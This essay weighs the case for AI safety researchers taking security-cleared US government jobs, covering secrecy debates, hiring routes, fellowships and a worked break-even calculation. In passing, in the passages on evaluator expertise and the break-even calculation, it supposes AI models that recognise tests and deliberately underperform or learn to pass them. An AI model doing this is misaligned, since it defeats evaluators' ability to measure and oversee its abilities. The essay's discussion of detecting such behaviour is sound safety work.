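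Daniel Kokotajlo once thought openness was the greater danger because a public announcement would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that they were already racing about as hard as they could and that China would find out anyway. He noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, but Soviet spies learned of it. Security experts at leading AI companies have told him they assume China has already penetrated their companies, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. If they are right, secrecy would mainly keep information from the public and independent scientists. This argument is weaker for American competitors, which probably lack spies as good as the Soviet Union's and could learn a lot from a public announcement.

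Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in which companies would keep the weights secret but tell the public what their best internal systems could do and why they believed those systems were safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access for testing. He guessed that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower on the problem, and he accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

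Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo agree that model weights need protection, but they disagree about how much outsiders should know about the models' capabilities and safety. A researcher who sides with Kokotajlo could in good conscience take a cleared job protecting weights from theft, but might refuse to help write a secret argument that a model is safe. Kokotajlo's reasoning also gives such a researcher a reason to join, because if only a few dozen people are going to check the most dangerous system ever built, one more careful person among them could matter a great deal. But the people choosing that group would probably expect a known advocate of openness to leak information.

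In *Locked Down*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht assumes that the security agencies will gain more control over frontier AI. He published the essay in the summer of 2026, the day after the White House refused to release its testing framework. He describes a ratchet in which a scare leads officials to overreach, critics reverse some of the new controls, and the rest remain. Classification reinforces this pattern because once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to do the next task, and nobody outside can check.

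Leicht doubts that anyone can stop this, so he wants to distribute the resulting power. He would keep civilian agencies involved alongside the intelligence agencies, have Congress pass at least a minimal law soon, and give real authority to evaluators outside government. After the Hugging Face break-in, two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, got the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht thought many people would have been much less comfortable with an overconfident intelligence agency doing it. He argued that if outside evaluators became better than the NSA at testing models, the agency could no longer claim that its competence entitled it to the work.

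A skilled evaluator who joined the NSA would make its secret tests a little better but would also strengthen its case for running them alone. Working at METR instead would weaken that case. The civilian alternative also looks less secure than it did. Leicht took the Commerce centre's recovery as a sign that officials eventually bring back people who do good work, but he wrote before the reports of White House pressure on the centre.

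### Scarce expertise and who would otherwise fill the post

The advisers' main reason for joining is that the government has too few people who understand AI. The Institute for Law and AI's interviews also suggest a shortage, and Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) urges the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. But officials may still ignore an expert whose skills are scarce, as seems to have happened to the Commerce centre's testers in June. An agency may also be short of people for reasons that will soon affect the next recruit, such as budget cuts or political purges.

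How much a researcher adds depends on who would get the post otherwise. Suppose the NSA wants someone to write tests of new models' hacking ability, and the runner-up is an experienced cyber specialist with no interest in AI safety. The specialist might well write better tests, but the safety researcher might ask whether a model recognised the test and held back, in which case a low score would understate its ability. The researcher adds much more if the agency would otherwise have left the post empty, and little if the runner-up is another safety researcher.

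The choice also depends on how hard the researcher would be to replace in their current job. A nonprofit with three people who can explain model testing to journalists may take a year to replace one who leaves.

Clearance requirements probably affect who the runner-up for a job is. Researchers who care most about speaking in public will tend to turn cleared jobs down, and vetting and politics will remove some of the rest. Those who remain may be more comfortable with secrecy than the field as a whole, which would make someone sceptical of secrecy more valuable in a cleared office, provided the office keeps them on.

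The same reasoning is a poor excuse for doing work one thinks is harmful, though people sometimes use it that way, arguing that someone else would do the work anyway. An agency that prefers one candidate to another presumably expects that person to do the job better, so if the job is harmful, that person would likely do more harm than the other candidate.

Some of the best work in government may be preventing bad policies. Federal employees interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) said it was fairly rare for them to be responsible for something remarkably good. More often, they thought they had helped by stopping policies that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours could not check their accounts, and most people like to think they have averted a disaster. But if the employees are right, a researcher could be very useful in a cleared job without any visible achievement,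 and outsiders would struggle to tell that researcher from a useless one.

### A division of labour between insiders and outsiders

AI safety researchers don't all have to make the same choice. Some can take cleared jobs while others criticise the government in public. There is some historical support for this split, since officials found it easier to ignore confidential advice when nobody outside government was making the same argument.

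The arrangement depends on insiders and outsiders being able to help each other, but classification prevents insiders from sharing most of what they learn. An insider can read everything the outsiders publish and bring a good idea to a meeting, but usually can't tell them that the idea failed in a secret test or that everyone is working on the wrong problem. The insider can press for an unclassified summary or ask the agency to clear an outside expert, but a superior must approve either one.

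Outsiders may also misread the researchers' silence. If several well-known safety researchers worked at the NSA, politicians might reasonably suppose that the agency had the danger under control. The researchers might believe the opposite and be unable to explain why. Primack and von Hippel found that officials had used the names of distinguished advisers to provide similar reassurance.

Few people both understand frontier models and can explain them to a senator, and if several of them took clearances in the same year, the public debate would suffer. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) similarly worries that as companies draw professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. By that standard, a government job is a better use of scarce experts than a company job, because it puts their expertise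 toward governing. However, unlike a professor, who can train fifty students, a cleared analyst can train only people who also have clearances.

### Keeping options open

80,000 Hours advises people to stay flexible because policy can change suddenly after a shock. In *The US AI policy landscape*, it gives the example of the pandemic, which quickly turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers. Anyone who takes up a subject only when it becomes urgent may be too late. Waiting is even riskier for jobs that require vetting. An expert who applied to the NSA the day after an AI disaster could spend most of a year waiting for clearance, while a colleague with an active clearance might start within weeks.

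Cleared experience can also help people later in their careers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA as foreign spies target AI companies. But those people were hired for their knowledge of espionage, so their success tells us little about a machine learning researcher's prospects. After two years of testing models in secret, that researcher may have no work to show a new employer.

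A clearance keeps fewer options open than it seems to. Eligibility eventually lapses, and the U.S. Intelligence Community warns that it may not speed up the next application. The duty of secrecy is permanent, and former holders may avoid a subject because they can no longer remember which facts about it were secret.

80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should work on AI sooner and put less time into building general credentials. A year of waiting for a clearance would take up a large part of that time. But if Leicht is right that more of the subject will become secret each year, people without clearances will also lose options by staying where they are.

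### Complicity in a race

Some researchers want no involvement in a race between the United States and China to build more powerful AI. The June memorandum gives them grounds for concern, because Trump wanted controllable AI largely for military use. Research that makes a model obey its operators could lower the chance of losing control of it, but it could also make generals more willing to use the model.

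Aschenbrenner would answer that an American lead makes caution possible. That is true only if someone uses the lead to be cautious. So far there is little sign of this, and in September Trump rejected calls from the companies themselves to slow down. Kokotajlo thinks a serious slowdown would require countries to agree to proceed carefully together. People with access to intelligence would probably have to check whether China was keeping such an agreement, so even a committed opponent of the race might want some safety researchers to hold clearances.

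The particular job probably matters more than the employer. Someone who protects weights from theft does not speed China up and, if Aschenbrenner's example is right, may slow American companies by about a tenth. A colleague who adapts the newest models for the battlefield may do the reverse. A researcher can ask about the duties before accepting a job, but managers can reassign staff, and need-to-know rules can hide the purpose of the work, as secrecy did for many Manhattan Project workers.

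Some people would refuse to work on weapons even if somebody worse took the job. They are deciding what they are willing to do themselves, and no estimate of their influence can show that they are mistaken.

### The comparison with joining an AI company

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether to join the companies that build frontier models, and many of the arguments about government roles are similar. An insider gets better information, may influence colleagues, and learns things that will be useful later. But the work may speed up the AI race, colleagues may change the insider's views for bad reasons, and the insider's presence may make the employer look more responsible than it is.

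A company's safety team works for an organisation that makes money by building more capable models. If the team makes those models easier to control, the company can sell more of them and build the next one sooner. An NSA tester doesn't face this problem in the same form, because the agency doesn't compete to sell frontier models. The tester's work could instead contribute to weapons, surveillance, or decisions that outsiders can't challenge.

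The comparison between joining an AI company and taking a cleared government role is weakest on freedom to speak publicly. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the move and gave some of his views on safety-minded people working at AI companies. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations first and said that he was speaking only for himself. Someone joining the NSA could perhaps publish a similar essay about their motives, but a year later they could not write freely about whether the work had turned out as they had hoped.

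A company can also release people from their promises. Until May 2024, OpenAI financially pressured departing employees to agree not to criticise it, but it stopped after a public outcry. The NSA could not release a former employee from a secrecy agreement just because of press criticism. Losing a clearance also shuts someone out of all cleared work, whereas company staff who fall out with one employer can try another.

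Government is easier to leave than an AI company in one respect, because its staff have no unvested shares to lose by resigning. But quietly obstructing a government policy, even one that seems reckless, is harder to justify than pushing a company towards caution, because voters chose the government and nobody elected the company's executives. Civil servants can object, refuse an unlawful order or resign, but someone who took the job intending to slow the administration down in secret would give a fair point to those in the administration who criticise AI safety staff.

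AI safety researchers may also no longer be able to avoid the clearance question by joining a company. According to Horizon, Anthropic and the Energy Department ran the first evaluation of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment in 2024. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 7 December 2026) relays a Reuters report on possible NSA rules for using AI in cryptography, which could require clearances for the work and give the government a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work in the area. If similar rules reached other kinds of AI research, a scientist at a private company could face vetting and secrecy without applying for a government job.

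## How the choice differs by role, timing and person

Cleared work can mean a career at the NSA or a job on an AI company's defence contract, and a researcher who would hate one might do well in the other. Some of the newer routes into government are short, and several don't always require a clearance. The main options compared roughly as follows in early December 2026.

| Route | Access | Speech limits | Length | Ease of leaving |
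|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent intelligence or defence post | Potentially the widest, within need to know | Lifelong secrecy, often with review of some writing | Open-ended | Staff can resign, but the secrecy continues |
| National laboratory | Weapons data and classified test facilities at some laboratories | Lifelong secrecy for cleared staff; lighter on open projects | Open-ended | Fairly easy; some staff can move to open work |
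| Short fellowship | Depends on the host office | The host's rules, plus secrecy if cleared | Usually one or two years | Easy, with a natural end date |
| Tech Force tour | Mostly an agency's own systems; some military work | Federal employee rules, plus secrecy if cleared | Two years | Easy, with a natural end date |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve (planned) | Unknown; perhaps classified files in a crisis | Unknown; lifelong secrecy for any cleared members | Unknown; probably short call-ups | Unknown |
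| Cleared work at an AI company | The company's models, plus whatever secrets its contract requires | Company confidentiality and lifelong secrecy | As long as the job or contract lasts | Costly for anyone with unvested shares |
| Uncleared government work | Internal debates and some company data, but no secrets | Ethics rules on nonpublic information | Varies | Easy |

Permanent intelligence posts may give the best view of the whole industry. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies in the voluntary testing programme. A new tester might therefore see nearly every unreleased American model or only two or three, and would probably not learn how many before joining.

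Outside organisations run most of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which also do work for other agencies and clients. The laboratories have their own large scientific workforce, according to Horizon. A tester there is therefore more likely to have colleagues who can spot a bad experiment than a tester in an office with four technical people.

### Tech Force and War Force

Tech Force is the largest of the new short routes. OPM, the federal personnel office, launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into agencies for two years, and aimed for 1,000 people in the first cohort. On 17 November 2026, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that about 500 engineers were at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

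OPM handles applications centrally and then offers candidates to agencies, which was supposed to make hiring quick. It began doing this around April. By May it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June, so most of the 500 arrived in the second half of the year. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that onboarding still took a long time even when Tech Force supplied the candidate.

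Another official was temporarily put on administrative leave over a complaint about the programme, FedScoop reported. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, had written on LinkedIn in August that the legal preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His complaint was about a hiring rule, so criticism that contains no secrets may still be risky for a Tech Force recruit without a clearance.

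Many Tech Force jobs have little to do with AI safety. The participants OPM named at launch include the Internal Revenue Service and the agency that runs Medicare, so a recruit could easily spend two years on tax or health insurance systems. However, the June executive order told OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the programme, and that work is closer to what a model evaluator might want.

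The military has its own branch of Tech Force, called War Force after the administration's name for the Defense Department, the Department of War. It began in June 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*) and is meant to recruit hundreds of engineers who know AI, machine learning, automation or data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*).

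The War Force announcement, quoted in Tucker's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026), promised young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". Recruits have reason to be sceptical about the policymaking. Tucker's title suggests that the department mainly wants people to put AI to use, and a junior engineer hired to install a model may have little say in whether it is safe enough.

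### Fellowships and other short appointments

Horizon's main fellowship pays for one or two years of full-time work in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a think tank, and applicants choose which of the three to apply for. The latest round, for jobs that begin in 2027, closed to applications on 30 August 2026, according to a notice from Rutgers. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Senior fellows, a new level typically for people with at least 12 years of experience, can lead a team's work or advise senior officials, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

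Horizon pays fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, but the host directs their work, according to terms reposted by Opportunity Desk, a site that lists such programmes. A fellow in a federal office therefore takes direction from that office, not from Horizon or its funders.

In June 2026 Horizon also launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who could start sooner. Applications closed on 22 July, and candidates then had interviews, a short work test and reference checks. The fellowship is only for US citizens. According to Opportunity Desk's copy of the terms, Horizon preferred people with a current or past clearance because several possible host offices require one, but it expected that some placements would not need one. It is unclear how many of these fellows had started work by early December.

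The legal form of a short appointment affects who can take it and what they can do. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, compared three forms in its 2025 study of how the government could bring in experts during an AI crisis. An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost with the expert's normal employer, such as a university, but for-profit companies such as Anthropic don't qualify. An agency can instead appoint a company researcher as an expert or consultant, but that person may not do work that regular staff already do. Schedule A, which lets agencies skip the usual competition for a job, allows a wider range of work but has no cost sharing.

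LawAI found that hiring by any of these methods routinely takes three to six months, so "rapid" should be read as rapid compared with normal federal hiring.

### The planned reserve

The AI National Security Strategic Reserve would be a pool of vetted outside experts whom the government could call on when needed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum describes it as a reserve of "top non-governmental experts", but the memorandum itself required OPM only to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve within 120 days. OPM could have met that deadline, 3 October, by holding a few planning meetings. By early December, there seemed to be no published terms and no public sign that anyone had joined.

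LawAI had proposed something similar. Under its plan for a reserve, the government would clear experts before a crisis, appoint them as special government employees for short stints, and give them pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Members would train together regularly so that they didn't first meet in an emergency. LawAI suggested housing the reserve in the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST. The memorandum assigns the first steps to OPM and doesn't settle whether members would hold clearances.

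*Speed Over Caution* (2026), the Small Wars Journal staff's summary of the memorandum, called the reserve "novel and untested" and predicted problems with clearance times, intellectual property and pay. Employers might also be reluctant to release staff in an emergency. If a new model started breaking into banks, the company that built it would need its best security researchers at least as badly as the government did.

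Joining a reserve could suit a researcher who wants to help in an emergency without leaving outside work. But a cleared reservist who spent three weeks reading intelligence on stolen model weights would still be bound to secrecy for life.

### Cleared work at an AI company

AI companies need some cleared staff because the government uses their models on classified networks. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department in early 2026, during the department's dispute with Anthropic. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, said the agreement lets OpenAI build its own safeguards into the system and have its own engineers on hand where the department uses it. The employee expected this to be hard, partly because the company knew less about military uses and partly because of "the added complexities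 of clearance".

The post also makes a good argument for having safety-minded people in such jobs. Its author thought that any government abuse of AI would be harder to detect in classified settings, and noted that the public might never have learned of the NSA's past overreach if Edward Snowden, a contractor, hadn't leaked documents about its surveillance. A cleared engineer who sees how officials use a model may be one of very few people able to notice a problem, though the engineer couldn't write about it publicly.

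OpenAI's agreement did not at first cover the NSA or the Defense Department's other intelligence agencies, and its leaders promised to announce any change. But according to Small Wars Journal, which cites no source, cleared AI specialists already work under an arrangement between Anthropic and the NSA. The June memorandum offers companies help with staff vetting, which could mean more clearances or just better screening for spies.

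A company researcher with a clearance can combine knowledge of how the company trained a model with knowledge of how the government uses it, which are usually separate. They must also follow both the company's and the government's secrecy rules. If the government withdraws the clearance, the company may be able to move them to research that doesn't require one, which an intelligence agency generally can't do.

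### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show how useful a cleared job would have to be. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a researcher is planning her next 36 months, and each month of her present work outside government is worth 1. If she stays, the total is 36. If she applies for a cleared job, vetting takes 9 months, each worth only 0.9 because she has forms to fill in and avoids starting long projects. She has a 0.7 chance of getting the clearance. If she is cleared, she spends 18 months in the job, each worth an unknown amount, *i*, and then 9 months outside government, each worth 0.8 because she can no longer speak as freely. If she is refused, she spends the remaining 27 months outside government, each worth 1.

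The expected value of applying is:

9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × (18*i* + 9 × 0.8) = 21.24 + 12.6*i*

This is more than 36 only if *i* is above about 1.17, which means a month in the cleared job has to do about 17 per cent more good than a month of her present work.

If officials remove her after 4 months, she has 23 months left outside at 0.8. The value of applying becomes 29.08 + 2.8*i*, so *i* has to exceed about 2.47. Few people could be confident of that, but this threshold assumes that she is certain to lose the job early. If she puts the chance of early removal at one in four, the threshold is about 1.26.

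Other changes to the example have smaller or larger effects than one might expect.

| Change to the example | *i* must exceed about |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Chance of approval is 0.5 | 1.20 |
| Later outside months are worth 1 | 1.07 |
| Later outside months are worth 0.5 | 1.32 |
| The period is 60 months | 1.44 |
| The job ends after 4 months | 2.47 |

The chance of approval matters little if she keeps her present job while she waits, because a refusal would then mean only nine months of slightly slower work. The speech limits matter more, especially over a longer period, because she would live with them for years after an 18-month job. Experience could have the opposite effect. If what she learned inside made her later months worth 1.1 instead of 0.8, the threshold would fall to about 1.02.

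The calculation assumes that a job produces the same value every month, but government work often doesn't. A tester might do 17 months of forgettable work and in the other month stop the NSA from relying on a test that a dangerous model had learned to pass. That one act would justify the whole job if it were worth about 21 months of her outside work, which seems possible. If she had only a one in ten chance of doing it, it would have to be worth about 211 months, or more than 17 years. Preventing some disasters would easily be worth that much, but multiplying a small chance by a large enough disaster makes almost any job look worthwhile.

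It also leaves out harm. If the work helped the military use a model before it was safe, *i* could be negative. It doesn't account for who would otherwise fill the post, unless she lowers *i* to allow for a good runner-up. She also has to guess *i* before seeing the classified part of the job.

### When to apply

Timing affects the value of the job more than it affects the threshold. If vetting took 3 months instead of 9, the threshold would rise a little, to 1.19, because she would leave the job sooner and spend more of the period under speech limits. But after a long wait, the decision she wants to influence may already have been made. A researcher who began a nine-month process in December 2026 would finish around September 2027, well after the intelligence chief's task force is due to report. AI may shorten parts of vetting, as a DCSA official said in June, but it would be unwise to plan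 on it.

An 18-month job that began in September 2027 would fall almost entirely under the present administration, with only two months under the next president. Someone who thinks the risk of early removal comes mostly from this administration could instead start vetting in spring 2028 and be ready near the change of president. They would give up more than a year of possible influence, and nobody knows whether the next president will be any more favorable to AI safety researchers.

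People with an active clearance have a much easier choice. They can often start quickly, and they already have secrecy obligations from earlier work, so the next job may add few new limits. For them, *i* may need to be only slightly above 1. In June, Horizon advised that the following six months would be among the best for joining. That advice made most sense for this group, because many people who began the clearance process from scratch that month would still have been waiting when the six months ended.

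### Three invented people

Ben is an American who tests models at a nonprofit. Few people outside the field know his name, and he rarely writes for the public. Speech limits would affect him little, so each month he later worked outside government might still be worth 1, and *i* would have to exceed only about 1.07. Even if he lost the job after 4 months, the threshold would be about 1.32.

A job writing or running tests at the NSA or a weapons laboratory could well be worth that much to Ben, if the duties match the advertisement. His main worry should probably be his career afterwards. He can't show secret work to his next employer, so his later months might be worth less than 1 after all. If only he and one other person at the nonprofit can run a certain kind of test, his outside month may also be worth more than he assumes.

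Helen is an American with a widely read newsletter on AI policy. Congressional staff call her when a bill comes up. If speech limits halved the value of her later work, she would need an *i* of about 1.32 for a full 18-month job, but about 4.2 if she lost the job after 4 months.

These thresholds understate the gap between Helen and Ben, because *i* measures the job relative to a person's own outside work. If a month of Helen's writing does as much good as two months of Ben's testing, a cleared job that scores 1.4 for him scores 0.7 for her, assuming they would do it equally well. Helen would need a post where her skills count for much more, such as advising the person who decides which models to restrict. An uncleared year in a congressional office might suit her better. She would have to be discreet in the job and keep some confidences afterwards, but she could return to her newsletter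 without a lifelong duty to protect classified information.

Sofia is Brazilian and works on AI safety in California with a green card. She can't get a clearance in the normal way because she isn't a US citizen, so her chance of approval is zero and applying isn't worthwhile at any value of *i*. LawAI counts the citizenship rule among the main obstacles to bringing in experts during a crisis.

Sofia has other ways into policy. Horizon's main fellowship accepts green card holders, though Opportunity Desk notes that non-citizens may be ineligible for placements that need a clearance. A think tank or one of the congressional offices that can employ her would be a more realistic host than the Pentagon. At an AI company, she could work on a model's safeguards in the ordinary research division, and cleared colleagues could adapt them for secret networks. She could also look at Britain's AI Security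 Institute, which has looser nationality rules.

Sofia could seek cleared work if she became a US citizen, which green card holders can usually apply to do after five years. Until then, her freedom to speak may become more useful as colleagues who are citizens take jobs in which they can't speak freely. If most of the US citizens in AI safety took cleared jobs, the field would depend heavily on people like her to explain the subject in public.

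### Which steps can be reversed

Applying is easy to reverse. An applicant can withdraw at any time, and will mostly have lost some hours and a little privacy, since the government keeps the information it has already collected. A refusal is harder to undo. The applicant can usually apply again later, but must report the earlier refusal on the SF-86.

The first losses often come from leaving the current job. A nonprofit may fill the post, and a company employee who resigns usually loses any unvested shares. People may also have to sell their remaining shares, which LawAI thinks especially discourages them from taking short appointments, because they would give up an investment for a few months of work. Someone who sells and then leaves government after four months can buy the shares back only at the new price. Ethics rules may also restrict some kinds of work after a government job, even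 a brief one.

A researcher can resign from nearly any of these jobs, but can't undo signing the secrecy agreement or seeing classified material.

Someone who is unsure can put off lasting commitments. Ben could stay at the nonprofit until his clearance comes through, and ask for leave instead of resigning. He could ask the agency which nondisclosure and review agreements he would have to sign, and have a lawyer read the unclassified forms. If he mainly wants to learn whether government work suits him, he could learn a good deal from a year at the Commerce Department's testing centre in a job that doesn't require clearance, and he could leave without a lifelong duty of secrecy.
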